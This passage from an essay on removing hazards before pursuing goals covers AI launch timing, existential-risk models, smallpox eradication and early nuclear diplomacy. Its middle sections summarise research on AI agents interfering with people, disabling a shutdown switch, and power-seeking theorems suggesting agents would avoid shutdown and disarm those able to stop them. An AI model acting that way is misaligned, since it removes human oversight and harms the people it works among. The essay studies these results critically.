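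Häggström correctly notes that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of killing everyone, but it does so only under narrow conditions. In the basic model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk fell by just 0.1% a year, the best delay would be about 17 years. With no progress and a 3% discount rate, it would be best never to launch.

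Häggström's objection about people's preferences is harder to answer. The paper mostly measures how long and how well people live, but people also care about what happens to others and to the world after they die. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for family but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren. That argument leaves out concern for people not yet born, which Häggström says he has.

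Häggström also asks who has the right to take the gamble. A patient consents to surgery, but nobody has asked most of the world's population about superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can analyse the options without settling who should choose. He also expects the actual decision process to fall short of the moral ideal. Both answers are reasonable but limited, and they make surgery a poor analogy for a launch that some people would impose on everyone else.

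Another objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the timing. He says that if it became clear that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because existing people would lose no more by waiting that long than they now would by waiting ten years. He also models an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 0.07% a year as soon as a system is ready. If the risk at that point is 80%, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 34 years at 1.5%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he says it is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. His main tables therefore apply if there is no breakthrough, and the best wait is longer for anyone who expects one.

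Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The 97% figure is only the level of risk at which life expectancy breaks even under the simplest assumptions, and in the later models waiting is usually better at much lower risks. One commenter predicted that people would ignore the caveats and quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

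## Whether hazards stay removed

The break-even formula assumes that a hazard, once removed, stays away. In the valley, a ten-year cleanup that cuts the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% is worth 905 harvests, compared with 100 for planting at once. But suppose the neighbours upstream still want water, and each year after the reservoir is emptied there is a 1% chance that they build another dam as dangerous as the first. The villagers then have about a century on average before a new dam is built, and if they go on farming under it, cleaning first is worth only about 165 harvests.

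They could instead drain each new reservoir as it appears, losing ten years of harvests each time. That plan is worth about 464. Under either plan, draining isn't worthwhile if the neighbours would rebuild within about 12 years on average. A cleanup doesn't have to last forever to be worth doing, but most of its value can depend on what happens long after it is finished.

### Thorstad's argument

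The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) applies this point to humanity in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He starts with a simple model in which each century that humanity survives is worth one unit, the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and nothing has value after extinction. If the risk per century is r, the expected value of the future is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

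At a risk of 20% per century, slightly above Ord's one in six, the future is worth only four centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five, because people would be certain to reach the end of the century and would then face the same future as before, worth four. The gain is one century whatever the risk was, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to protect.

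| Change to a future with 20% risk per century | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 |
| No risk this century | 5 |
| No risk for ten centuries | 14 |
| 10% less risk in every century | 4.6 |
| 90% less risk in every century | 49 |
| Risk of 0.1% in every century | 999 |

In this model, removing hazards temporarily can't justify much delay. If humanity gave up everything of value this century to remove the century's risk, it could expect four centuries' worth of value afterwards, the same as if it had done nothing. Bostrom's claim that one percentage point of safety is worth ten million years of delay therefore depends on the future being long after the immediate danger has passed. If risk stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of civilisation.

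Such a cut is also worth less if the risk is higher. At a constant 2%, cutting the same percentage point would be worth fifty years. The gap widens if later centuries are better than earlier ones. If the value of a century grew with the square of its number, so that the hundredth was worth 10,000 times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5 present centuries at a risk of 20%, but almost 50,000 at 0.2%.

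Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty. Anyone who thinks the risk is high now can hold that claim only if they also expect the risk to fall a long way and stay low. He doesn't conclude that reducing the risk is pointless. A century of life for billions of people is a great deal, and he allows that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

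The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period before such a fall in risk the "time of perils". Thorstad models this as some number of centuries with a 20% risk each, followed by a much lower risk forever. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
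|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short because humanity must survive all of it to benefit from what comes after. At 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving twenty is about 1%. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give that figure for 0.01%.)

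### Wisdom and other worlds

People who consider the present unusually dangerous mostly blame new technology. Since technology will keep advancing, their reasoning seems to imply that the danger will grow. They need to explain why the trend would reverse.

Ord's explanation is that humanity is still immature and may grow up. It could acquire virtues such as prudence and patience, then build the institutions that existential security requires. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about why this should happen soon or how far it would reduce the risk. He tries to fill in the argument by supposing that humanity unites. A country with 5% of the world's population bears only about a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent one as that country has now. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% requires a two-hundredfold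 reduction. He argues that patience has limits too, because voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

The figure of twenty measures how much more a united world would care about a catastrophe. The resulting fall in risk could be larger or smaller than twentyfold, depending on what safety measures cost. If an effective measure costs ten times what it is worth to any single country, no country would pay for it alone, but a twentyfold increase in concern would make it worthwhile. However, nobody has identified measures that would together cut the risk two-hundredfold, so the argument from wisdom still rests on the hope that they can be found.

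The second explanation is that humanity will spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would protect people well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, so removing them would leave his total of one in six almost unchanged. Most of his total comes from engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of the Earth. Settlements light years apart might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for millennia, and by then the dangerous period would no longer count as short. Rendall criticises Thorstad's treatment of space in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), but he too suspects that humanity won't last without a "real game-changer".

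Thorstad sets aside one candidate for that role, advanced AI, which might put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage all the other risks. He says only that the question is too difficult for his paper. This is a large omission, because many people who are pessimistic about this century are worried mainly about AI. For them, as in Bostrom's analysis of superintelligence, the arrival of advanced AI may be both the greatest danger and the most likely way out of danger.

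### Whether wealth brings safety

Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils comes from economics. As countries get richer, some kinds of pollution rise and then fall, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they become willing to pay for clean air. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this reasoning to existential risk in a 2020 draft paper, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

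The new model begins without any policy, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Technology passes through every level once. The total danger from a given level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster reduces it. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving, moving faster improves that chance. Stopping would be fatal in the long run, because humanity would face the hazard rate of its present technology forever. The authors argue that going back a century wouldn't help either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

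This doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever be safe. To do that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps, then

consumption = A·x, and hazard rate = D·A^α·x^β,

where D, α and β are fixed positive numbers. More technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the future isn't yet worth much, so the hazard rate climbs. Later, people are rich enough that further consumption matters little to them, while a catastrophe would cost them everything. The planner then cuts x faster than technology adds danger, and the hazard rate falls.

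The hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if two conditions hold. First, β must exceed α, which means that society could lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Second, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, must be above 1. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last. The paper cites several empirical studies in support of a value above 1.

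In the illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate today is 0.1%. The hazard rate peaks at about 0.18% in about 25 years, then declines slowly, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. The model's long-run formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, while consumption grows by 0.8% a year. The share of potential consumption that society gives up for safety eventually approaches 100%, and society remains comfortable only because its potential consumption has become so large.

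In this simulation, suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Achieving that gain would take a lot of work if Ord is right about how hard it is to advance everything by even a year. The result seems more useful as a reason not to slow everything down, since a general slowdown would also delay the wealth and tools that make people safer.

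A cleanup-first plan for humanity could therefore include some economic growth, just as a plan for villagers who need grain while they dig would include some planting. But a plan that allows growth no longer puts off the positive goal entirely.

### What the growth model leaves out

Thorstad made three main objections to the 2020 draft. The draft treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. It assumed that more spending would buy more safety, but safety technology can itself be dangerous. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also be used to steer one towards the Earth, and Ord opposes developing it for that reason. Finally, the draft assumed that society would divide its resources in the best way, although every country would rather leave the expense to others.

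Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the new version withstands his criticism. It answers the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. It answers the second less well, because setting β above α simply assumes that sacrifices for safety work well enough. They concede much of the third, and note that other researchers consider actual spending on existential safety far too low, even for people who care little about the distant future.

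They also construct a case in which faster growth is disastrous. Suppose safety policy improves over time, regardless of wealth, so that the hazard rate after t units of time is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. The effect of faster growth therefore depends on whether safety improves because people get richer or only because time passes. If treaties and laws take decades to negotiate at any level of wealth, faster growth leaves people exposed to dangerous levels of technology for longer.

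There is some evidence that wealth shifts priorities. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy can be read as a turn towards safety. But climate change does visible damage before it becomes catastrophic, so voters can respond, whereas an engineered pandemic might give no such warning. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons at any level of consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if a transformative AI system's values became fixed before people realised that growth was increasing the risk, people might never take the protective measures.

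The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies, since that is a transition risk. If doubling the pace of discovery exactly doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same, because each year is twice as dangerous but there are half as many of them. If it more than doubles the yearly danger, faster discovery increases the total. A planner who responds with stricter safety measures can make speed the better choice again, but partly because a single sacrifice in the model protects against every experiment under way. That assumption is reasonable for a system that monitors sewage for new diseases, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

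In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a much weaker claim than that faster growth is always safer. The model provides a plausible reason why risk could fall after a dangerous period, which Sagan never supplied, but it can't show whether real governments will respond as the model's planner does.

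### Several hazards at once

Removing one hazard does little good if another soon strikes. Suppose the valley lies below two identical cracked dams, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year, and unavoidable landslides add another 0.01%. The villagers can expect to survive about 50 years (1/0.0201 ≈ 49.8). Removing one dam raises this to 99 years, and removing both raises it to 10,000. The first removal therefore adds only 49 years, while the second adds about 9,900.

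Removing one dam can therefore look like a mistake even when it would be an excellent part of a larger plan. If each removal permanently reduced the village's harvests by 60%, removing one dam would leave it with the equivalent of 40 full harvests, fewer than the 50 it could expect by doing nothing, so a council that judged each removal separately would reject both. But removing both dams would leave the village with 16% of each harvest for 10,000 years, the equivalent of 1,600 full harvests.

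*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies a different case and finds the opposite danger. Its catastrophes destroy part of what people consume but kill no one, and most can strike repeatedly. In the simplest example, two coming catastrophes will each halve future consumption, and preventing either costs 35% of consumption now and later. People should prevent only one, even though they would give up as much as 40% to prevent either one alone. Paying for the first project leaves them poorer, so the second payment hurts more. Their wellbeing on the paper's scale is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both.

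The two cases differ because only one leaves survivors. When a catastrophe leaves people alive but poorer, the threat of a second one makes them value protection against the first more. In Martin and Pindyck's example, people would pay 40% to prevent a catastrophe when there are two threats, but only 33% when it is the only one. When a catastrophe ends everything, a second threat makes protection against the first less valuable, because the second may destroy whatever that protection saved. Pessimism reduces the value of safety in Thorstad's model for the same reason.

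Martin and Pindyck summarise their result as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert the benefit and cost of each project into proportional changes in wellbeing, B and K, assuming that γ is above 1. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Picking projects one at a time can miss that set. In one example, the first project has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. Doing all three gives 1.37, but doing only the second and third gives 1.41. Doing many small projects can also make further ones not worth doing. If people face dozens of identical catastrophes, would pay 2% of consumption to prevent any one of them, and each costs 1.5% to prevent, they should prevent only about 17 when γ is 2, and about six when γ is 4.

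Halving a fatal hazard can be worth far less than half as much as eliminating it, whereas halving the chance of a catastrophe that people survive is worth more than half as much. Once the villagers have removed one dam, halving the hazard from the other would raise their expected survival from 99 to 196 years, about 1% of the gain from removing it. Similarly, under Ord's conception of existential security, a society that has dealt with most of its risks may still have most of the benefit to gain. But if the landslide risk were 0.5% a year instead of 0.01%, the village's expected survival would be only 200 years even with both dams removed, so it should find out how large the irremovable risk is before spending decades on the rest.

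If the villagers decide to remove both dams, they should begin with the one that gives the largest fall in hazard rate per year of work. Suppose one dam has a hazard rate of 1% and takes five years to remove, while the other has a rate of 2% and takes twenty. Removing the first cuts the hazard rate by 0.2 percentage points per year of work, compared with 0.1 for the second. If the villagers start with the first dam, it is gone after five years instead of 25, and their chance of surviving the whole cleanup is 58% instead of 52%.

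This ordering rule applies only once they have chosen the set and committed to finishing it. If they might run out of money halfway, they should also compare what each first step would be worth on its own.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the clearest case of a deadly hazard that people have removed from nature. It was killing roughly two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its eradication campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the WHO estimates that eradication saves more than $1 billion a year. Countries didn't have to put off their other goals, because the work took only a small share of their money and staff.

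Smallpox hasn't returned, but the virus still exists. In 1978, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham caught the disease, apparently from a laboratory in her building, and died. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and official stocks now remain only in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia. But in 2014, workers found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, and some still contained live virus.

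Eradicating smallpox has also made people more vulnerable to it. Once the disease was gone, countries stopped routine vaccination, which had side effects and cost money, so most people born since 1980 have no immunity. An escaped virus would spread more easily than it would have in 1970, and it would make a more effective weapon. The vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease, and the loss of immunity is probably one reason mpox has become more common. Removing a hazard can therefore make a disaster less likely but worse if it happens.

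Eradicating smallpox still looks well worth the risk of an escape. Suppose an escape today would kill 100 million people. If smallpox would otherwise have gone on killing two million a year, the yearly chance of such an escape would have to exceed 2% for eradication to cause more deaths than it prevents. Continued vaccination would have reduced the two million, which lowers the threshold, but governments also hold emergency vaccine stocks, which should make an escape less deadly. The comparison would be different for a hazard that did little harm in ordinary years but could end civilisation if it came back, because the rare disaster would then account for most of the expected harm.

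Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus. Keeping them allows research on vaccines and drugs, and because destruction is irreversible, there is some value in waiting to learn more before deciding. But keeping them also risks an accident or theft. Destruction would achieve less now than it would have in 1980, because scientists have since published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a close relative, from mail-order DNA. Even if the stocks were destroyed, governments would have to monitor laboratories and DNA suppliers for as long as anyone knows how to make the virus.

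## When the hazard is other people or other agents

Unlike a cracked dam, neighbours who learn that the villagers regard them as a hazard will probably react. They might arm themselves, hide what they are doing or attack first. They also have goals of their own, which may be worth as much as the villagers' goals, so removing them as a threat can destroy something valuable even if it succeeds.

Suppose two villages share a valley and either could attack the other. Peace is worth 1 to each of them, victory 0.9 and defeat 0, and whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time. Striking first is therefore worth 0.72, while waiting is worth 1 − 0.82p, where p is the chance that the other village attacks. Each village is better off waiting as long as it thinks p is below about 34%. But if one announces that it will remove every threat before it plants, the other has good reason to think p is much higher,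 and should then strike at once. The plan to make the valley safe then causes a war that neither village wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

### Agents that interfere

Researchers met a milder version of the problem when they tried to make artificial agents careful. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. One remedy is to penalise the agent for making its starting state unreachable. But Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, points out that some tasks require irreversible steps. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking the first egg already makes the starting state unreachable, so the robot gets no further penalty for wrecking the kitchen.

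Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. *Relative reachability* compares the agent's current state x with a baseline state b:

penalty = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from x to s. Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. If a world has ten states, and the agent could reach nine of them from the baseline but only six of those from its current state, the penalty is 0.3. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus a fixed weight times the penalty, so a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty.

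The researchers tested the idea in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In the first, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Doing so leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box, so both routes make the exact starting state unreachable. An agent with the simple penalty therefore receives the maximum penalty either way and takes the short route. An agent with the relative reachability penalty takes the longer one, because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

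The second gridworld is a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly leaves the dish alone. But an agent with a relative reachability penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state that contains it can be reached, and the agent is penalized as if it had caused that loss itself.

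Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The agent stops the customer from eating the sushi, an irreversible action, only because its designers told it to preserve options without saying whose actions it should leave alone.

### The baseline remedy

The remedy is to change the baseline to how the world would be if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for the loss. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. It does if some course of action scores higher than the default when the task reward is removed and only the reward for preserving options remains. The paper gives the agent credit for a possible future task only to the extent that it could also have done that task after following the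 default. It proves that this removes the incentive in worlds where each action always has the same result, but the proof doesn't cover worlds that involve chance.

The do-nothing baseline can also make an agent undo its own good work. In a variant of the conveyor-belt world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Some versions of the penalty make the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken by default. The 2018 paper avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step. The 2020 paper shows how this stepwise comparison fails. In its example, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the expected breakage when it opens the door. After that, a broken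 vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. A baseline that starts from the beginning of the task makes it shut the door, but the same kind of baseline made the other agent put the vase back on the belt. The comparison alone doesn't distinguish an agent's repair of its own damage from the reversal of its own good work.

Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline for judging an agent's effects. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. In another test, the agent could disable a switch that would turn it off before it reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in their options left it alone. However, the stricter penalty can also discourage useful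 changes.

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so it is practical only in very small worlds. The 2020 paper tests an approximation that learns from samples. The agent interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In the largest puzzle, an agent with no penalty caused three side effects per episode, and an agent using the approximation still caused about one.

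Judging an agent against a do-nothing baseline also removes its motive for cleanup. If the dam would burst anyway, the agent isn't penalized when it does, so it won't drain the reservoir unless someone makes that its task. This seems right when other people are involved, because an agent that treats every loss in the world as its responsibility has a reason to control everyone. Making it responsible only for its own effects leaves people to choose which hazards to remove.

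### Whether most goals favour seizing power

The sushi agent interfered because of how its designers wrote its reward. Some researchers expect capable agents to interfere with people whatever their reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical result along these lines. It defines an agent's power in a state as roughly the average value the agent could achieve from there, across many possible goals. Suppose each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single outcome, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the better one.

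Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in state A or in state B, and can reach A or B only by staying on. If the three outcomes have values of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, being switched off is best in only two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four. With 99 outcomes besides being switched off, staying on is best in 99% of the orders. Turner and colleagues' main result generalises this to agents that choose perfectly in a world with finitely many states. If one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to, then an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does at least as well by making the first choice, for at least half of the ways of reassigning the rewards. Such an agent therefore usually has reason to avoid being switched off.

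Anyone who can switch the agent off is then a hazard to its goal, and stopping them is a kind of cleanup. Turner and colleagues suspect that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, whereas they count all reassignments equally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result to any procedure that decides by the expected utility of outcomes, even if its choices are imperfect.

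*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that results like these don't show that AI threatens humanity. Power may be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and an agent may pursue some power without wanting enough of it to cause a permanent catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

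He makes three objections to Turner's result in particular:

- *It supports the wrong claim.* The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown. That matters a great deal if an agent already wants to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the agent would want to. Disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer people to deal with.
- *There may be an easy fix.* Suppose designers replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has eight lasting outcomes and the rest of the world has two, the same counting argument says that Dreamland is best for 80% of the orders. Anyone who accepts this has a simple way to make agents harmless. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same has given up counting states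 as a guide to behaviour.
- *Reassigned rewards say little about real agents.* Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. An agent's training may likewise make most of the reassigned goals very unlikely.

The Dreamland objection seems strong against the theorem as a forecast. It shows that the count depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes, and whether an action counts as irreversible depends on the same thing. Thorstad's optimism about training has weaker support. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. A model's account of what it would do is limited evidence of how it acts on its own for a long time.

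His objections matter less for an agent that deliberately follows a cleanup-first plan. Turner's theorem requires us to infer from the structure of the environment that an agent has a motive to remove threats, but an agent with this plan already has that motive. If the agent also puts minimising the chance of failure above everything else, as villagers following Roy's safety-first rule would, it will always have more people to disarm, because anyone left free has some chance of stopping it.

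### Making the surroundings safe for an agent

People can instead do the cleanup themselves before the agent begins. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls this *environment shaping*. In its example, a robot pushing a box across a room dirties a rug because its model of the room doesn't include the rug. The robot shows a person a few of its planned routes. The person estimates the damage and picks the change that prevents the most harm for the effort it takes, such as moving the rug or covering it with a protective sheet. The robot then plans again. If it can no longer finish its task well enough, or the change doesn't reduce the damage, the person undoes the change and tries another.

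In simulations with a rug and a vase, five or fewer sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented all the damage without altering the robot's route. In a driving simulation, people could fill potholes or lower speed limits. Trying every available change prevented all the damage after ten sample routes, even though the car could take trips up to 25% worse than the best one. Teaching the agents from human feedback worked less well here, partly because they had no way to represent what they were damaging.

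Environment shaping also reverses who decides what counts as a hazard. The sushi agent treated the customer as the source of a loss and acted against him, whereas here people treat the robot as the source of the danger and decide what to protect. Environment shaping works only if people control the surroundings and can predict the agent's behaviour, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit it to undesirable effects that aren't catastrophic. The robot also doesn't resist. It replans after each change but never hides a route or moves the rug back, while governments trying to make each other less dangerous can't count on the other side not to resist.

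### Inspection first or disarmament first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. On 14 June its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

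Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and they would work out controls separately. He also rejected any limit on the veto.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs while the Soviet Union was building its own and before anyone could check. The losses were also hard to reverse. The Americans would still have known how to build bombs, but replacing them would have taken time, and the Soviet Union could not have taken back what foreign inspectors had learned about the location of its factories.

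In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets later offered periodic inspections of declared facilities, which the Americans considered inadequate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

It is hard to tell whether a better sequence would have worked. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and he might have refused any plan that required him to stop it. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll the month after Baruch's speech, which probably made their offer less convincing. A partial solution to the general difficulty is to split both concessions into small steps and take them together. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did something like this. The two countries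 destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from each side watched the other. Neither had to disarm first, and cheating at any one step would have gained little.

### Threatening war to prevent one

Some people thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would let no country outside its firm alliances make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them.

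The philosopher Bertrand Russell was a surprising supporter of a hard line, since he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War and would later campaign for nuclear disarmament. In a private letter of September 1945, he wrote that only an American war against Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. The next month he came close to doing so in the magazine *Cavalcade*. He proposed that a confederation led by the United States control atomic weapons, and he believed that war would be justified if the Soviet Union still refused to join after being given time to think. In a lecture in December 1947, he suggested that a strong alliance should tell the Soviet Union to join or face war, and he was inclined to think that the Soviets would give way.

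In November 1948 Bertrand Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet policy stayed aggressive, there were three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far more terrible war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war. Russell denied it in *The Times*, saying he had urged only that the democracies be ready to use force and make that clear. In 1953 he called the claim that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention. But in a 1959 BBC interview he said that the claim was entirely true and that he didn't repent of his earlier position. He said he had hoped the threat of war would be enough, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

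Russell mostly proposed a threat rather than an unprovoked attack, and the threat would have killed nobody if it had worked. But whether the policy was right still depends partly on what would have happened if the Soviet Union had refused.

Comparing expected deaths makes preventive war too easy to justify. Suppose an early war would kill 10 million people and permanently remove the danger of a later war that would kill 500 million. The early war would save lives on average if the chance of the later one was above 2%. Almost any government could convince itself that a rival has a 2% chance of starting a terrible war, and the rival could make the same calculation.

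The first two of the seven premises hold reasonably well here. A large nuclear war could do permanent damage, and humanity might have a very long future to lose. The third concerns what is lost by waiting, and in this case the pressure came from a deadline whose date nobody knew. Shortly before the Soviet test of 1949, American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for it.

The fourth premise, that the cleanup must carry less risk than it removes, is much more doubtful. In May 1949 an American military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Russell was probably wrong to expect a fairly quick victory.

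The world has since gone 77 years without the war he feared, which is evidence against his pessimism, but weaker than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would still be 46%.

The fifth premise also fails, because a Soviet defeat would not have removed the danger permanently. People would still have known how to build a bomb. Britain, an ally, secretly decided to build its own in January 1947 and tested it in 1952, and France and China followed in the 1960s. The United States would have had to threaten or control one country after another for as long as that knowledge existed. Russell understood this, so he wanted a world government as well as a victory.

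The sixth premise fails most clearly. A preventive war would have killed millions of people who had attacked nobody, based on a guess about what their government might do later. That would be a much worse wrong than any the villagers may do to their neighbours by draining a shared reservoir. Threatening war without starting one was easier to defend, but it might have made the Soviet Union rush its programme, hide it better or invade western Europe while it still could.

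A world government created by ultimatum would also have settled much of what came afterwards, contrary to the seventh premise, because whoever held the bombs would have written the constitution. The same worry applies to a "pivotal act", in which one group uses powerful AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems.

### Policing the whole world

In November 1945 Russell warned the House of Lords that atomic bombs would soon become much cheaper and more destructive, and he described the principle of the hydrogen bomb. An EA Forum entry on the *vulnerable world hypothesis* cites this speech as part of the idea's history. Hydrogen bombs turned out to need the resources of a large state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if they hadn't.

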